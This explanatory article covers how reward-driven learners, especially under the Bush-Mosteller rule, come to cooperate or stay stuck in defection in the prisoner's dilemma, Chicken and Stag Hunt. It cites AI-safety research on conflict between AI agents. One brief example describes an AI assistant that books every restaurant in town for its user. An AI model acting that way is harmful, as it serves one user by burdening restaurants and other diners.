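# How reinforcement learning from rewards and penalties shapes cooperation among learning agents

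## Social dilemmas and agents that learn from their own payoffs

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries an action, receives a payoff, and then takes that action more often if the payoff was good and less often if it was bad. Psychologists first studied this process in animals. Economists and sociologists later used it to model people, and engineers now train many artificial intelligence (AI) systems with versions of it. A single agent learning this way in an unchanging environment tends to move towards the action with the highest payoff. With two such agents, the outcome is harder to predict because each agent's payoff depends on what the other does, which changes as the other learns. The pair may settle into cooperation, settle into lasting harm to both, or keep switching.

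Researchers often study cooperation among learning agents in social dilemmas, which are games where everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, yet each player has a reason to defect. A "game" here is any situation where each party's payoff depends on everyone's choices. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an arms race, where both countries would gain from disarming but neither wants to disarm while the other builds up.

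### Three games

In the simplest social dilemmas, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives one of four payoffs. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T (temptation), and the cooperator gets S (sucker). Mutual cooperation gives each player R (reward), and mutual defection gives each P (punishment). These traditional names can mislead when the players are learners, because P may act as a reward or a penalty depending on the level with which the learner compares it.

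Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) describe two reasons to defect in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*. A player may defect out of greed, because defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one (T > R), or out of fear, because cooperating with a defector yields less than defecting too (S < P). Chicken involves only greed, Stag Hunt involves only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma involves both. The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, assigned to different outcomes, can produce all three games.

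| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of payoffs | T > R > P > S | T > R > S > P | R > T > P > S |
| T: defect on a cooperator | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| R: both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| P: both defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S: cooperate with a defector | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Greed (T − R) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fear (P − S) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Clifton also requires that 2R exceed T + S, a condition all three columns meet. Without it, steady cooperation might not be the best joint outcome, because two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

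The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and cooperating means swerving. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone, so cooperating means waiting for the stag and risking going home with nothing.

Mutual defection is the harmful conflict in all three games, but the amount of harm differs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation, and in Stag Hunt, 1 instead of 4. In Chicken, mutual defection is the crash, which gives both drivers 0, their worst outcome. A driver heading for a crash gains by swerving alone (1 instead of 0), but in the other two games, a player facing mutual defection loses by cooperating alone (0 instead of 1).

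*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "conflict" more broadly, for any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a game where interests partly diverge. An outcome is off the frontier if some player could gain without another losing. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, only mutual defection meets this definition. In Stag Hunt, the mismatched outcomes also meet it, because the lone hare hunter gets 3 and the abandoned partner gets 0, while each would get 4 if both hunted stag.

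### What Nash equilibrium predicts, and what it leaves open

The usual tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that neither gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection pays 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. Stag Hunt has one equilibrium in which both cooperate and another in which both defect, because the best reply to either action is the same action. (It also has one in which both randomise evenly.)

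In Chicken, the best reply is the opposite action, so there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and if both act on that preference they crash. In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. With the payoffs above, each swerves half the time. Swerving then earns 2 on average (half of 3 plus half of 1) and going straight also earns 2 (half of 4 plus half of 0), so neither driver gains by changing how often they swerve. In this equilibrium, even perfectly rational drivers crash, the worst outcome of the game, in a quarter of their meetings.

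The analysis so far covers a single play, but learning needs repetition, and repetition creates more equilibria. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, with probability δ of another round after each one. Both play grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. Each expects a total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 4 immediately and at most 1 in every later round, for an expected total of at most 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more, so grim trigger is then a Nash equilibrium in which both players always cooperate. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, for any δ. Nash equilibrium therefore allows both the best joint outcome and the worst, and does not determine which one a given pair will reach.

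There are other equilibria in between. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists four types of symmetric equilibria for "memory-one" players, whose next move depends only on the last round: both cooperate, both defect, the two alternate, or they use "equalizers", strategies that fix the other player's average payoff whatever that player does. The result is for the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. The prisoner's dilemma in the table is a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and an extra 1 added to every payoff.

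According to *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021), a stable pair of learners who each pursue their own payoff typically misses the outcome that would be best for the two of them. The paper also reports that brief encounters in a large population can reverse this result if learners have some freedom to choose their partners. The game and its equilibria are the same in both settings, which differ in who meets whom and for how long.

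An equilibrium is a resting point, but identifying one doesn't show how agents reach it or how long that takes. Hammond and colleagues argue that studying equilibria alone is too limited for adaptive agents. They prefer to treat the agents' strategies as variables that change under a learning algorithm, with settings such as the learning rate (how far one outcome moves an agent's behaviour) as parameters. Such a system can come to rest, but it can also cycle or behave chaotically. The transient period before any resting point may take up most of the time an agent spends learning, and in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues criticize research on cooperation for paying little attention to it.

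### Learning without a model of the other player

A player who reasons its way to an equilibrium needs the payoff table, some view of what the other player wants, and the ability to work out best replies, but a reinforcement learner can do without all of these. The psychologist Edward Thorndike, who ran animal experiments in the late nineteenth century, described this kind of learning in his law of effect, which Izquierdo and colleagues quote in its 1911 wording. The law doesn't refer to other players or to the future. It says that responses that bring satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely when it recurs, while discomfort has the opposite effect. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change.

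An independent learner does this in games, updating from its own actions and payoffs without modeling the other agent's learning. It does not need to know that another agent exists. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier contrast independent learners with learners that try to estimate the value of joint actions (the combination of all agents' actions) and the other agents' strategies.

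The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this handicap. An independent learner may receive 3 for cooperating in one round and 0 for cooperating in the next, but it cannot attribute the drop to the other player's switch to defection. If it then tries defection and receives 4, it will defect more. Its partner, who has just received 0 for cooperating, will probably also defect more, and both will end up receiving 1 without either having reasoned that defection is the best reply. Reward-driven learning can thus lead to the Nash outcome of the single game. Whether the learners stay there depends on whether a payoff of 1 acts on them as a reward or a penalty.

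Izquierdo and colleagues report that the evidence for such simple learning in people is strongest when subjects know only the payoffs they receive and may not realise that they are in a strategic situation. This kind of learning is closer to standard practice in machines. Clifton notes that most research on deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) concerns "model-free" agents, which learn the value of their actions from rewards and build no explicit model of the world.

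### Yardsticks for repeated play

A learner's average payoff can usefully be compared with its maximin, the largest payoff that a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In these dilemmas the maximin is the larger of S and P, which is 1 in every game with the payoffs above. A player can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt, and by cooperating in Chicken. An agent that averages less than 1 over a long run is doing worse than it could have done by ignoring the other player.

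Two strategies besides grim trigger serve as reference points. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Barfuss and colleagues call it surprisingly successful against much more complicated strategies. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last action after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs of 3 and 4 count as good, and payoffs of 0 and 1 count as bad.

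Two players who share any one of these strategies will cooperate indefinitely if they start out cooperating. They differ in what follows a mistake. Suppose that one player defects by accident in the prisoner's dilemma:

- Under grim trigger, both players are defecting for good within two rounds, and each earns 1 from then on.
- Under tit-for-tat, the two take turns at defecting on each other, with payoffs of 4 and 0, and each averages 2 until another accident intervenes.
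- Under win-stay, lose-shift, the player who slipped has earned 4 and defects again, while its partner has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both now get 1, both switch, and cooperation is back in the second round after the slip.

Clifton therefore regards grim trigger as an extremely dangerous way to promote cooperation, even though it forms an equilibrium when players can detect every defection. He suggests training more forgiving punishment policies, similar to tit-for-tat. But forgiveness can also lower an agent's payoff. Against an opponent that always defects, win-stay, lose-shift alternates between payoffs of 0 and 1 and averages one half, which is below the maximin, while tit-for-tat loses only the first round.

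Win-stay, lose-shift is also the closest of the three to the law of effect. A player needs to know only its own last action and whether its own last payoff was satisfactory, so an independent learner can follow the rule. It is an extreme form of reinforcement, in which a single outcome fully determines the next move. Most learners adjust only partially after each outcome, as in the Bush-Mosteller rule, a formula from the 1950s that changes the probability of an action gradually.

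### Why AI researchers ask about this

Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, concerns conflict between AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. In January 2020 he observed that multi-agent training, in which AI systems learn together, was emerging as a way to produce generally intelligent agents, and that nobody yet knew how it would affect their cooperativeness. He asked whether such agents would come to accept a loss to punish those they perceive as unfair, as people do, and whether ordinary adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a system misbehave, would uncover a tendency to make destructive threats.

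Five years later, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, judged that such questions were still largely unanswered, including whether agents rewarded for doing better than others are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their absolute performance. They gave two reasons to answer them. First, making every AI agent faithful to its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. Their low-stakes example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Second, more capable agents may produce worse outcomes where goals differ, although failures between agents with the same goal should become rarer as agents communicate and reason better.

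The Bush-Mosteller rule and its relatives are far simpler than any modern training method. This makes them easy to analyse, but it is unclear whether such simple reward-driven updating describes how trained agents come to avoid harmful conflict. Even for basic algorithms, the conditions under which agents learn to cooperate are contested, according to *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023). It is also unclear what rewards and penalties each contribute. In the prisoner's dilemma they seem to play different roles: a payoff of 1 must act as a penalty to push two learners out of mutual defection, and a payoff of 3 must act as a reward to keep them cooperating once they both do so.

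## The Bush-Mosteller rule and how two learners escape mutual defection

The Bush-Mosteller rule describes a player by the probability that it cooperates in the next round. Each payoff raises or lowers this probability. Two players who follow the rule can escape mutual defection without communicating, planning ahead or knowing the game's payoffs, but they need luck. The rule is simple enough that we can calculate most of the escape by hand.

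### From animal experiments to social dilemmas

In the early 1950s the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller built a mathematical model of gradual learning. In the model, each response has a probability and each kind of event has an "operator", a formula that turns the old probability into a new one. An event might be turning left in a maze and finding food. The operators are linear. If the old probability is p, the new one is αp + (1 − α)λ, where λ is the limit the probability would approach if the same event kept happening, and α sets how slowly it gets there. With λ = 1 and α = 0.9, each event moves the probability a tenth of the remaining way to 1.

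Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, applied the model to verbal learning, dogs in avoidance training, rats that found rewards in a T-shaped maze, and people choosing between two options. They also examined when two operators "commute", meaning that the order of two events does not affect the final probability. Two operators commute only if they share a limit or one of them leaves the probability unchanged. Neither condition holds in a social dilemma, because some outcomes push a player towards cooperation and others towards defection, so the escape from mutual defection depends on the order of events.

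Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah applied the model to the prisoner's dilemma in a 1965 book. Unlike the rat in the maze, each player in this game has a payoff that depends on another learner. Building on their work, the sociologist Michael Macy showed in 1991 that agents who seek rewards and avoid penalties can escape mutual defection through a random sequence of rounds in which both make the same move, as recounted in *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange* (Flache and Macy, 2006). He called this process stochastic collusion. In 2002 Macy and Andreas Flache extended the analysis to Chicken and Stag Hunt, using an elaborated version of the model in which the size of each payoff determines the size of the step. The formulas used here come from that version, which Izquierdo and colleagues later replicated.

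### The two formulas

After each round the player compares its payoff with its aspiration level A, the payoff that separates rewards from penalties. The result is the stimulus s:

s = (payoff − A) / max(|T − A|, |R − A|, |P − A|, |S − A|)

The divisor is the largest distance from A to any of the four payoffs, which keeps s between −1 and 1. A positive stimulus is a reward and a negative one is a penalty. Izquierdo and colleagues hold A constant and assume that it never equals a payoff, so every outcome is either a reward or a penalty.

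The second formula updates p, the probability of the action that the player has just taken:

- After a reward, the new probability is p + (1 − p)ls.
- After a penalty, the new probability is p + pls.

The learning rate l lies between 0 and 1. The two probabilities must sum to 1, so the probability of the other action changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Both lines are linear operators of the kind that Bush and Mosteller used. A reward moves p toward 1 and a penalty moves it toward 0, in each case by a fraction of the remaining distance equal to l times the size of the stimulus. Since l is below 1, the step never covers the whole distance, so a player who starts out undecided can come very close to certainty but never reach it.

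A player who follows the rule is an independent learner. Flache and Macy describe two habits that distinguish this learner from a rational player. The first is repeating an action that was good enough even though the alternative would have been better, which economists call "satisficing". After mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a payoff of 3 makes the player more likely to cooperate, although defecting would have earned 4. The second is abandoning a disappointing action even though the alternative is worse, which Flache and Macy call "dissatisficing". After mutual defection, a payoff of 1 makes the player more likely to cooperate, although cooperating while the other player defected would have earned 0. Both habits are mistakes in a single game, but two learners need both to reach lasting cooperation.

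### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and both players have A = 2. This is the average of the four payoffs, which is what a player would expect if both chose at random. Flache and Macy picked it for that reason, and because they wanted assumptions under which lasting cooperation is possible but not trivial. Subtracting A from the payoffs gives 2, 1, −1 and −2, and dividing these differences by 2 gives stimuli of +1 for T, +0.5 for R, −0.5 for P and −1 for S.

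Let l be 0.5, and let each player start with a probability of 0.5 of cooperating. The round can end in three ways:

- Both cooperate, and each gets 3. The probability of cooperating becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.
- Both defect, and each gets 1. The penalty applies to defection, whose probability becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375. The probability of cooperating is again 0.625.
- One defects and the other cooperates. The defector gets 4, and its probability of defecting rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The cooperator gets 0, and its probability of cooperating falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Both players now cooperate with probability 0.25.

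With these settings, whether a player's probability of cooperating, x, rises or falls depends only on whether the two moves matched. After matching moves, x rises by (1 − x)l/2. After a one-sided defection, x falls by xl, whether the player was the defector or the victim. With l = 0.5, a match moves x a quarter of the way to 1, and a mismatch halves it.

Because these two changes have different limits, 1 and 0, their order matters. A match followed by a mismatch takes a player from 0.5 to 0.625 and then to 0.3125. The reverse order takes the player from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.4375. Recent outcomes count more than earlier ones, so several matches in a row bring a player closer to 1 than the same number scattered among mismatches.

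If the two players start with different probabilities, the difference also shrinks, by a quarter after each match and by half after each mismatch. After ten rounds, at most 6% of it remains, and from then on both players can be described almost exactly by a single probability.

The Bush-Mosteller rule changes behavior in the same directions as win-stay, lose-shift, but less strongly. After mutual defection, each learner becomes only somewhat more likely to cooperate, and each chooses independently. If each started with an even chance of cooperating, both might now cooperate, but more likely only one or neither will.

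### Self-reinforcing and self-correcting equilibria

Macy and Flache identified two kinds of state that attract a pair of learners. They called both "equilibria", although neither is an equilibrium in Nash's sense, since no player is choosing a best reply.

In a self-reinforcing equilibrium, each player chooses one action with certainty and the outcome gives both a positive stimulus, so neither changes. Each outcome that gives both players payoffs above their aspiration levels corresponds to one such equilibrium. With A = 2, mutual cooperation is the only one in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, because both players get less than 2 from mutual defection, as does the cooperator when only one player defects.

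In a self-correcting equilibrium the players still randomise and still receive both rewards and penalties, but the expected pushes towards and away from cooperation cancel. For the prisoner's dilemma above, its position follows from the two changes just described. If both players cooperate with probability x, their moves match with probability x² + (1 − x)² and differ with probability 2x(1 − x). The expected change in x is the rise after a match times the chance of a match, minus the fall after a mismatch times the chance of a mismatch:

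[x² + (1 − x)²] × (1 − x)l/2 − 2x(1 − x) × xl

Taking out the common factor l(1 − x)/2 leaves

l(1 − x)/2 × (1 − 2x − 2x²)

The expected change is zero at the self-reinforcing equilibrium, x = 1, and when 2x² + 2x = 1, whose only positive solution is x = 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.37. The expected change is positive below this second value and negative above it, so x tends to move back toward it. The learning rate multiplies the whole expression, so it does not affect where the expression equals zero.

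Two players at this point defect together in 40% of rounds, cooperate together in 13% and make different choices in 46%. Their average payoff is √3, or about 1.73, which is above the maximin of 1 but far below the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. It is also below their aspiration level of 2, so on average they are dissatisfied and keep changing. With l = 0.5, each player's probability of cooperating rises from 0.37 to 0.52 after a round in which they make the same choice and falls to 0.18 after one in which they differ, although the expected change is zero.

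For Chicken, where S and P swap places, the same calculation gives an expected change of l(1 − x)(1 − 2x), so the self-correcting equilibrium is at x = 0.5. The expression for Stag Hunt is half this one, so its self-correcting equilibrium is also at x = 0.5.

In Chicken and Stag Hunt, 0.5 is also the probability of cooperating in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The values coincide because, at a probability of 0.5, a reward and a penalty of equal size move the probability equally far. The expected change there depends only on which action has the higher average payoff against a partner who cooperates half the time. With these payoffs, both actions average 2, so the expected change is zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting has the higher average payoff at 0.5, so learners settle below that value. They do not reach the Nash outcome of constant defection because the penalty for mutual defection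 becomes more frequent as they approach it.

### Why a zero expected change was not enough

Flache and Macy originally defined a self-correcting equilibrium as a point where the expected change is zero and both rewards and penalties remain possible. Izquierdo and colleagues found a point that meets both conditions but is not self-correcting.

The example is Stag Hunt with the same payoffs as before but with the aspiration level lowered to 0.5. Now a payoff of 1 is satisfactory, and only a player who hunts stag alone, and so gets 0, receives a penalty. If both players cooperate with probability x, the expected change in x is lx(1 − x)(2x − 1)/7. This is zero at x = 0.5, where the old definition would place a self-correcting equilibrium. But the expected change is positive just above 0.5 and negative just below it, so a small move away from 0.5 tends to grow, towards more cooperation if x rose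 and towards mutual defection if it fell.

The point attracts the pair from some directions. If one player rises a little above 0.5 while the other falls equally far below it, the expected changes move both back toward it. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle, after the shape of a mountain pass, which is the lowest place along the ridge and the highest place along the road that crosses it.

*Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2007) therefore tightens the definition. It replaces the random jumps with the smooth path the players would follow if every step were extremely small and equal to its expected value. A self-correcting equilibrium must be a resting point of this path, and the pair must return to it from every nearby position. The points at 0.37 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.5 in Chicken pass this test, as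 does the point in Stag Hunt when A is 2.

Under the new definition, a state can be both kinds of equilibrium at once, as mutual cooperation is in the modified Stag Hunt. Both players find it satisfactory, and the expected change near it leads towards it. In the prisoner's dilemma with A = 2, mutual cooperation is only self-reinforcing, because the expected change everywhere near it leads away from it.

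### How stochastic collusion works

If every round changed their behavior by the average amount, two learners in that prisoner's dilemma would keep cooperating with a probability of around 0.37 forever. They escape because actual rounds never produce the average change. Each round is either a match or a mismatch, and a long enough run of matches moves the pair too far for the usual setbacks to pull them back.

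The escape starts with mutual defection, which makes up three quarters of all matches at 0.37 and penalises both players for defecting. Both become more willing to cooperate at the same time, without either knowing that the other has changed. The penalties can help only if both players change together, because a player who becomes more cooperative alone will mostly meet a defector and be penalised for cooperating.

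A one-sided defection undoes this progress by making both players less likely to cooperate. The defector receives the largest reward in the game and becomes more likely to defect again, while the cooperator receives the largest penalty and becomes less likely to cooperate again. With l = 0.5, one mismatch more than cancels the gain from one match. If the players' probability of cooperating has risen from 0.37 to 0.52, a mismatch lowers it to 0.26.

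To break out, the pair must therefore avoid mismatches for several rounds in a row. Starting from 0.37, successive matches raise each player's probability of cooperating to 0.52, 0.64, 0.73, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.89. The chance of a match is about one half in each of the first three rounds and rises to about three quarters by the sixth. Once the probability of cooperating passes 0.5, mutual cooperation becomes more common than mutual defection, so the probability rises more often because cooperation is rewarded than because defection is penalized.

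Players who each start with a 0.37 probability of cooperating have about a 4.5% chance of six matches in a row. A pair that achieves this then has about a 39% chance of cooperating in every later round. If either player defects, both players' probabilities of cooperating fall from 0.89 or higher to about half that, back near the self-correcting equilibrium. They can then try again, and a few hundred rounds allow dozens of attempts.

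This "collusion" involves no agreement, since neither player signals anything or expects anything of the other. One player also can't lead the other out of mutual defection by cooperating unconditionally. Against a partner who always cooperates, a learner with A = 2 finds both actions satisfactory, but the 4 from defecting is a reward twice as strong as the 3 from cooperating, so on average the learner drifts towards defection. The two players have to change together, and because neither can see the other's probabilities, this happens only by chance.

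### Why the average points the wrong way

Near mutual cooperation, each player's probability of cooperating will most likely rise, but on average it falls. Suppose two players each cooperate with probability 0.9. Their moves match with probability 0.82, and both probabilities then rise to 0.925. With probability 0.18 only one player defects, and both fall to 0.45. The average change is a fall of about 0.06, although a rise is more than four times as likely as a fall.

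An analyst who looked only at expected changes would conclude that cooperation cannot last. Izquierdo and colleagues began with a similar puzzle. Macy and Flache reported that in some experiments every run "locked into" mutual cooperation, yet under the rule every outcome keeps a positive probability after any finite number of rounds. A run that starts from an intermediate probability therefore never strictly locks in, and if a computer shows a probability of exactly 1, that is probably a rounding error.

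Defection can remain possible in every round and still never happen again. Each mutual cooperation cuts the probability of defecting by a quarter, so these probabilities shrink fast enough that their infinite sum is small. For two players who start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating and l = 0.5, Izquierdo and colleagues calculate about a 44% chance that both will cooperate in every round from then on. Pairs that come near the self-reinforcing equilibrium can therefore stay there, even though the average movement leads away from it.

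Izquierdo and colleagues proved in a 2007 paper that escape is eventually certain in all three games if both aspiration levels lie above the maximin and below R. The pair then approaches certain mutual cooperation with probability 1, wherever it starts. The games considered here meet that condition, since A is 2, the maximin is 1 and R is 3 or 4. Earlier theorists had shown that mutual cooperation is a common long-run outcome for many learning rules with aspiration levels, but their models assumed inertia, a bias towards repeating the most recent action. The Bush-Mosteller rule has no such bias, so those results did not cover it.

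The proof assumes that the players never choose an action by mistake, and it doesn't establish how long they will take to reach cooperation. Mistakes can repeatedly break up cooperation, and small learning rates can make the wait for it extremely long.

### How often pairs escape in each game

In their 2002 simulations, Macy and Flache ran each game 1,000 times with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an aspiration level of 2, even starting odds of cooperating and a high learning rate. The share of runs that locked into mutual cooperation within 250 rounds was 0.66 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.96 in Chicken and 1.0 in Stag Hunt.

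With 1,000 runs, chance would move the lowest of these figures by only one or two percentage points, so sampling error does not explain the ranking. The figures describe how quickly pairs reach cooperation, since every pair eventually approaches it under these settings. The third of pairs that failed in the prisoner's dilemma had not yet escaped mutual defection. In one prisoner's dilemma run that Flache and Macy show, the players still broke off cooperation frequently between rounds 20 and 60 before they settled into it.

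The differences come from the rule itself. The table gives a player's probability of cooperating after one round when both players start at 0.5 and l is 0.5. All four outcomes of that round are equally likely.

| What happened | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Both defected | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| The player defected on a cooperator | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
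| The player cooperated with a defector | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.4375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In Chicken, a crash, which is mutual defection, gives both players the strongest possible push towards cooperation. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight gets 1, compared with 0 for the exploited player in the prisoner's dilemma, so its probability of swerving falls less. Suppose two players each cooperate with probability 0.9, and one defects while the other cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, both probabilities fall to 0.45. In Chicken, only the defector's falls that far, while its partner's falls to 0.675, so the pair has less cooperation to regain.

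In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation pays 4, the highest payoff, so each round of it closes half of the remaining distance to certain cooperation instead of a quarter. From an even start, the chance that both players cooperate in every round from the first is about 8%, compared with 0.8% in the other two games. Hunting hare while the partner waits for the stag pays only 3, so a player who does it is less tempted to defect again.

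Flache and Macy attribute the ranking to an interaction between the aspiration level and the two reasons to defect, greed and fear. Learners wait longest in the prisoner's dilemma, which combines the two. But the sizes of the four payoffs also matter. Using the same set of payoffs in every game makes R equal to 4 in Stag Hunt and 3 in the others, which alone doubles the reward for cooperating. A prisoner's dilemma with R = 3.9 would keep the same order of payoffs but reward mutual cooperation almost as much as Stag Hunt does. The differences between the three shares are therefore specific to these games and only partly due to the order of the payoffs.

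## The aspiration level, which decides what counts as a reward or a penalty

In the prisoner's dilemma, learners with an aspiration level of 2 treat the payoff of 1 from mutual defection as a penalty, while learners with an aspiration level of 0.5 treat it as a reward and become more likely to defect again. The aspiration level therefore determines which outcomes two learners can settle into.

### Which outcomes can become permanent

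An outcome can become permanent only if it gives each player a payoff above that player's aspiration level, A. The table lists these outcomes for two players with the same fixed A and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In a one-sided outcome, one player cooperates and the other defects.

| Aspiration level | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | All four outcomes | All four outcomes | All four outcomes |
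| 0 to 1 | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection | Mutual cooperation, both one-sided outcomes | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection |
| 1 to 3 | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation |
| 3 to 4 | None | None | Mutual cooperation |
| Above 4 | None | None | None |

A learner whose aspiration level is below the maximin of 1 may settle for no more than it could have guaranteed itself. Izquierdo and colleagues proved that if any outcome in these games satisfies both players, the pair ends up approaching one that does. If both players start out undecided, each of these outcomes has some chance of becoming permanent, so early luck can determine whether they cooperate or stay in a harmful outcome.

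Their example is the prisoner's dilemma with A = 0.5 and a learning rate l of 0.5. Even when both players began with a 0.9 probability of cooperating, only about 70% of simulated pairs settled into mutual cooperation, and the other 30% into mutual defection. Yet if both players cooperate with probability x, the expected change in x is −lx(1 − x)(1 + 2x)/7, which is negative everywhere between 0 and 1. Players with very small learning rates follow this average closely, so they would nearly always end in mutual defection, even from a cooperative start. Macy and Flache also concluded in 2002 that mutual defection attracts learners more strongly than mutual cooperation when aspirations are this low.

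If A lies between the maximin and R, the players can settle only on mutual cooperation, as in the earlier examples with A = 2. If A is above R, even mutual cooperation counts as a penalty for both players. In the prisoner's dilemma with A = 3.5, only a player who defects against a cooperator is rewarded, and its partner then gets 0, so the pair never settles. The expected changes in their probabilities of cooperating are zero when each cooperates with probability 0.43, and at that point each averages about 1.86 per round. With a lower aspiration level, such as A = 2, they could have settled permanently on mutual cooperation and received 3 each per round.

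*Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* describes a similar contrast in a game where players gain by matching each other's choices. Learners with low aspirations stuck to one action, while learners with high aspirations, who received mostly penalties, kept behaving more randomly.

### Chicken without crashes

In Chicken, low aspirations can remove the harmful conflict without producing cooperation. With A = 0.5, the stimulus is +1 for going straight while the other driver swerves, +0.71 for swerving together, +0.14 for swerving alone and −0.14 for a crash, so only a crash acts as a penalty.

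Suppose both drivers start with even odds of swerving, l is 0.5, and one driver swerves while the other goes straight. The driver who went straight now swerves with probability 0.25, and the driver who swerved does so again with probability 0.54. In the next round, the same outcome has probability 0.40 and the reverse has probability 0.12. A crash would undo little of this, because it lowers each driver's probability of going straight by only a fourteenth.

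Small differences between the drivers also tend to grow. If a driver swerves with probability x and the other with probability y, the expected change in x is

l(1 − x)(1 − y − 2xy)/7

This is zero when both probabilities are 0.5. But if one driver swerves with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, the first driver's probability tends to rise and the second's to fall. Slow learners therefore tend towards one driver always yielding, and which one depends on chance events early on. Mutual cooperation remains possible. With l = 0.5 and starting probabilities of 0.5, the drivers have about a 3% chance of both swerving in every round from the first. They may also reach lasting cooperation later, but when they are close to it, their probabilities move away from it on average.

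When one driver permanently yields, nobody crashes, and neither driver could gain without the other losing. This outcome is not a conflict as Hammond and colleagues use the term, and it is a Nash equilibrium of the game played once. Yet the yielding driver gets 1 per round, which is its maximin, while the other gets 4. Each would get 3 under mutual cooperation. Counting crashes would not reveal this difference in payoffs.

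Raising both aspiration levels to 2 makes it impossible for either driver to yield permanently, because a payoff of 1 then counts as a penalty for swerving. However, the drivers crash more often before they reach mutual cooperation. Slow learners would spend a long time near the self-correcting equilibrium, where a quarter of all rounds end in a crash.

The players may also have different aspiration levels. If one driver in Chicken has A = 2 and the other has A = 0.5, mutual cooperation can become permanent, but so can the outcome in which only the driver with the lower aspiration level yields. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same aspiration levels leave mutual cooperation as the only outcome that can become permanent, because mutual defection no longer satisfies both players. A higher aspiration level for one player would therefore help both players in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken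 it may help only that player.

### When aspirations follow experience

So far A has been fixed, but a learner that has received 3 for a hundred rounds might come to expect it. Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, write the adjustment as a weighted average of the old aspiration level and the latest payoff:

new A = (1 − h)A + h × payoff

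The number h, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the aspiration level moves. Macy and Flache call this adjustment habituation. With h = 0 the aspiration level never changes, and with h = 1 the player compares each payoff with the one before it. (The baseline in policy-gradient training is often a moving average of the same kind.)

Habituation weakens the rewards that sustain cooperation. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 each cooperate with probability 0.9, and that the aspiration level A starts at 2, the learning rate l is 0.5 and the habituation rate h is 0.1. As long as both cooperate, A climbs from 2 to 2.1, then 2.19, and on towards 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. The reward for cooperating depends on the gap between 3 and A, which shrinks by a tenth every round. If A had stayed at 2, each round of cooperation would have cut the probability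 of defecting by a quarter. With habituation, each player's probability of defecting levels off at about 0.011 instead of continuing to fall, so one of the two will defect about once every 45 rounds.

A defection's payoff of 4 also raises the defector's aspiration level from about 3 to 3.1. If both agents cooperated in the next round, the defector's payoff of 3 would be a mild penalty.

Mutual defection, by contrast, becomes easier to accept. As two players repeatedly receive 1, their aspiration levels fall towards 1, and the penalty that might have made them stop defecting fades. A player's aspiration level can even fall below 1. If it starts at A = 2 and the player cooperates with a defector seven times in a row, A drops to 0.96, and mutual defection then acts as a reward.

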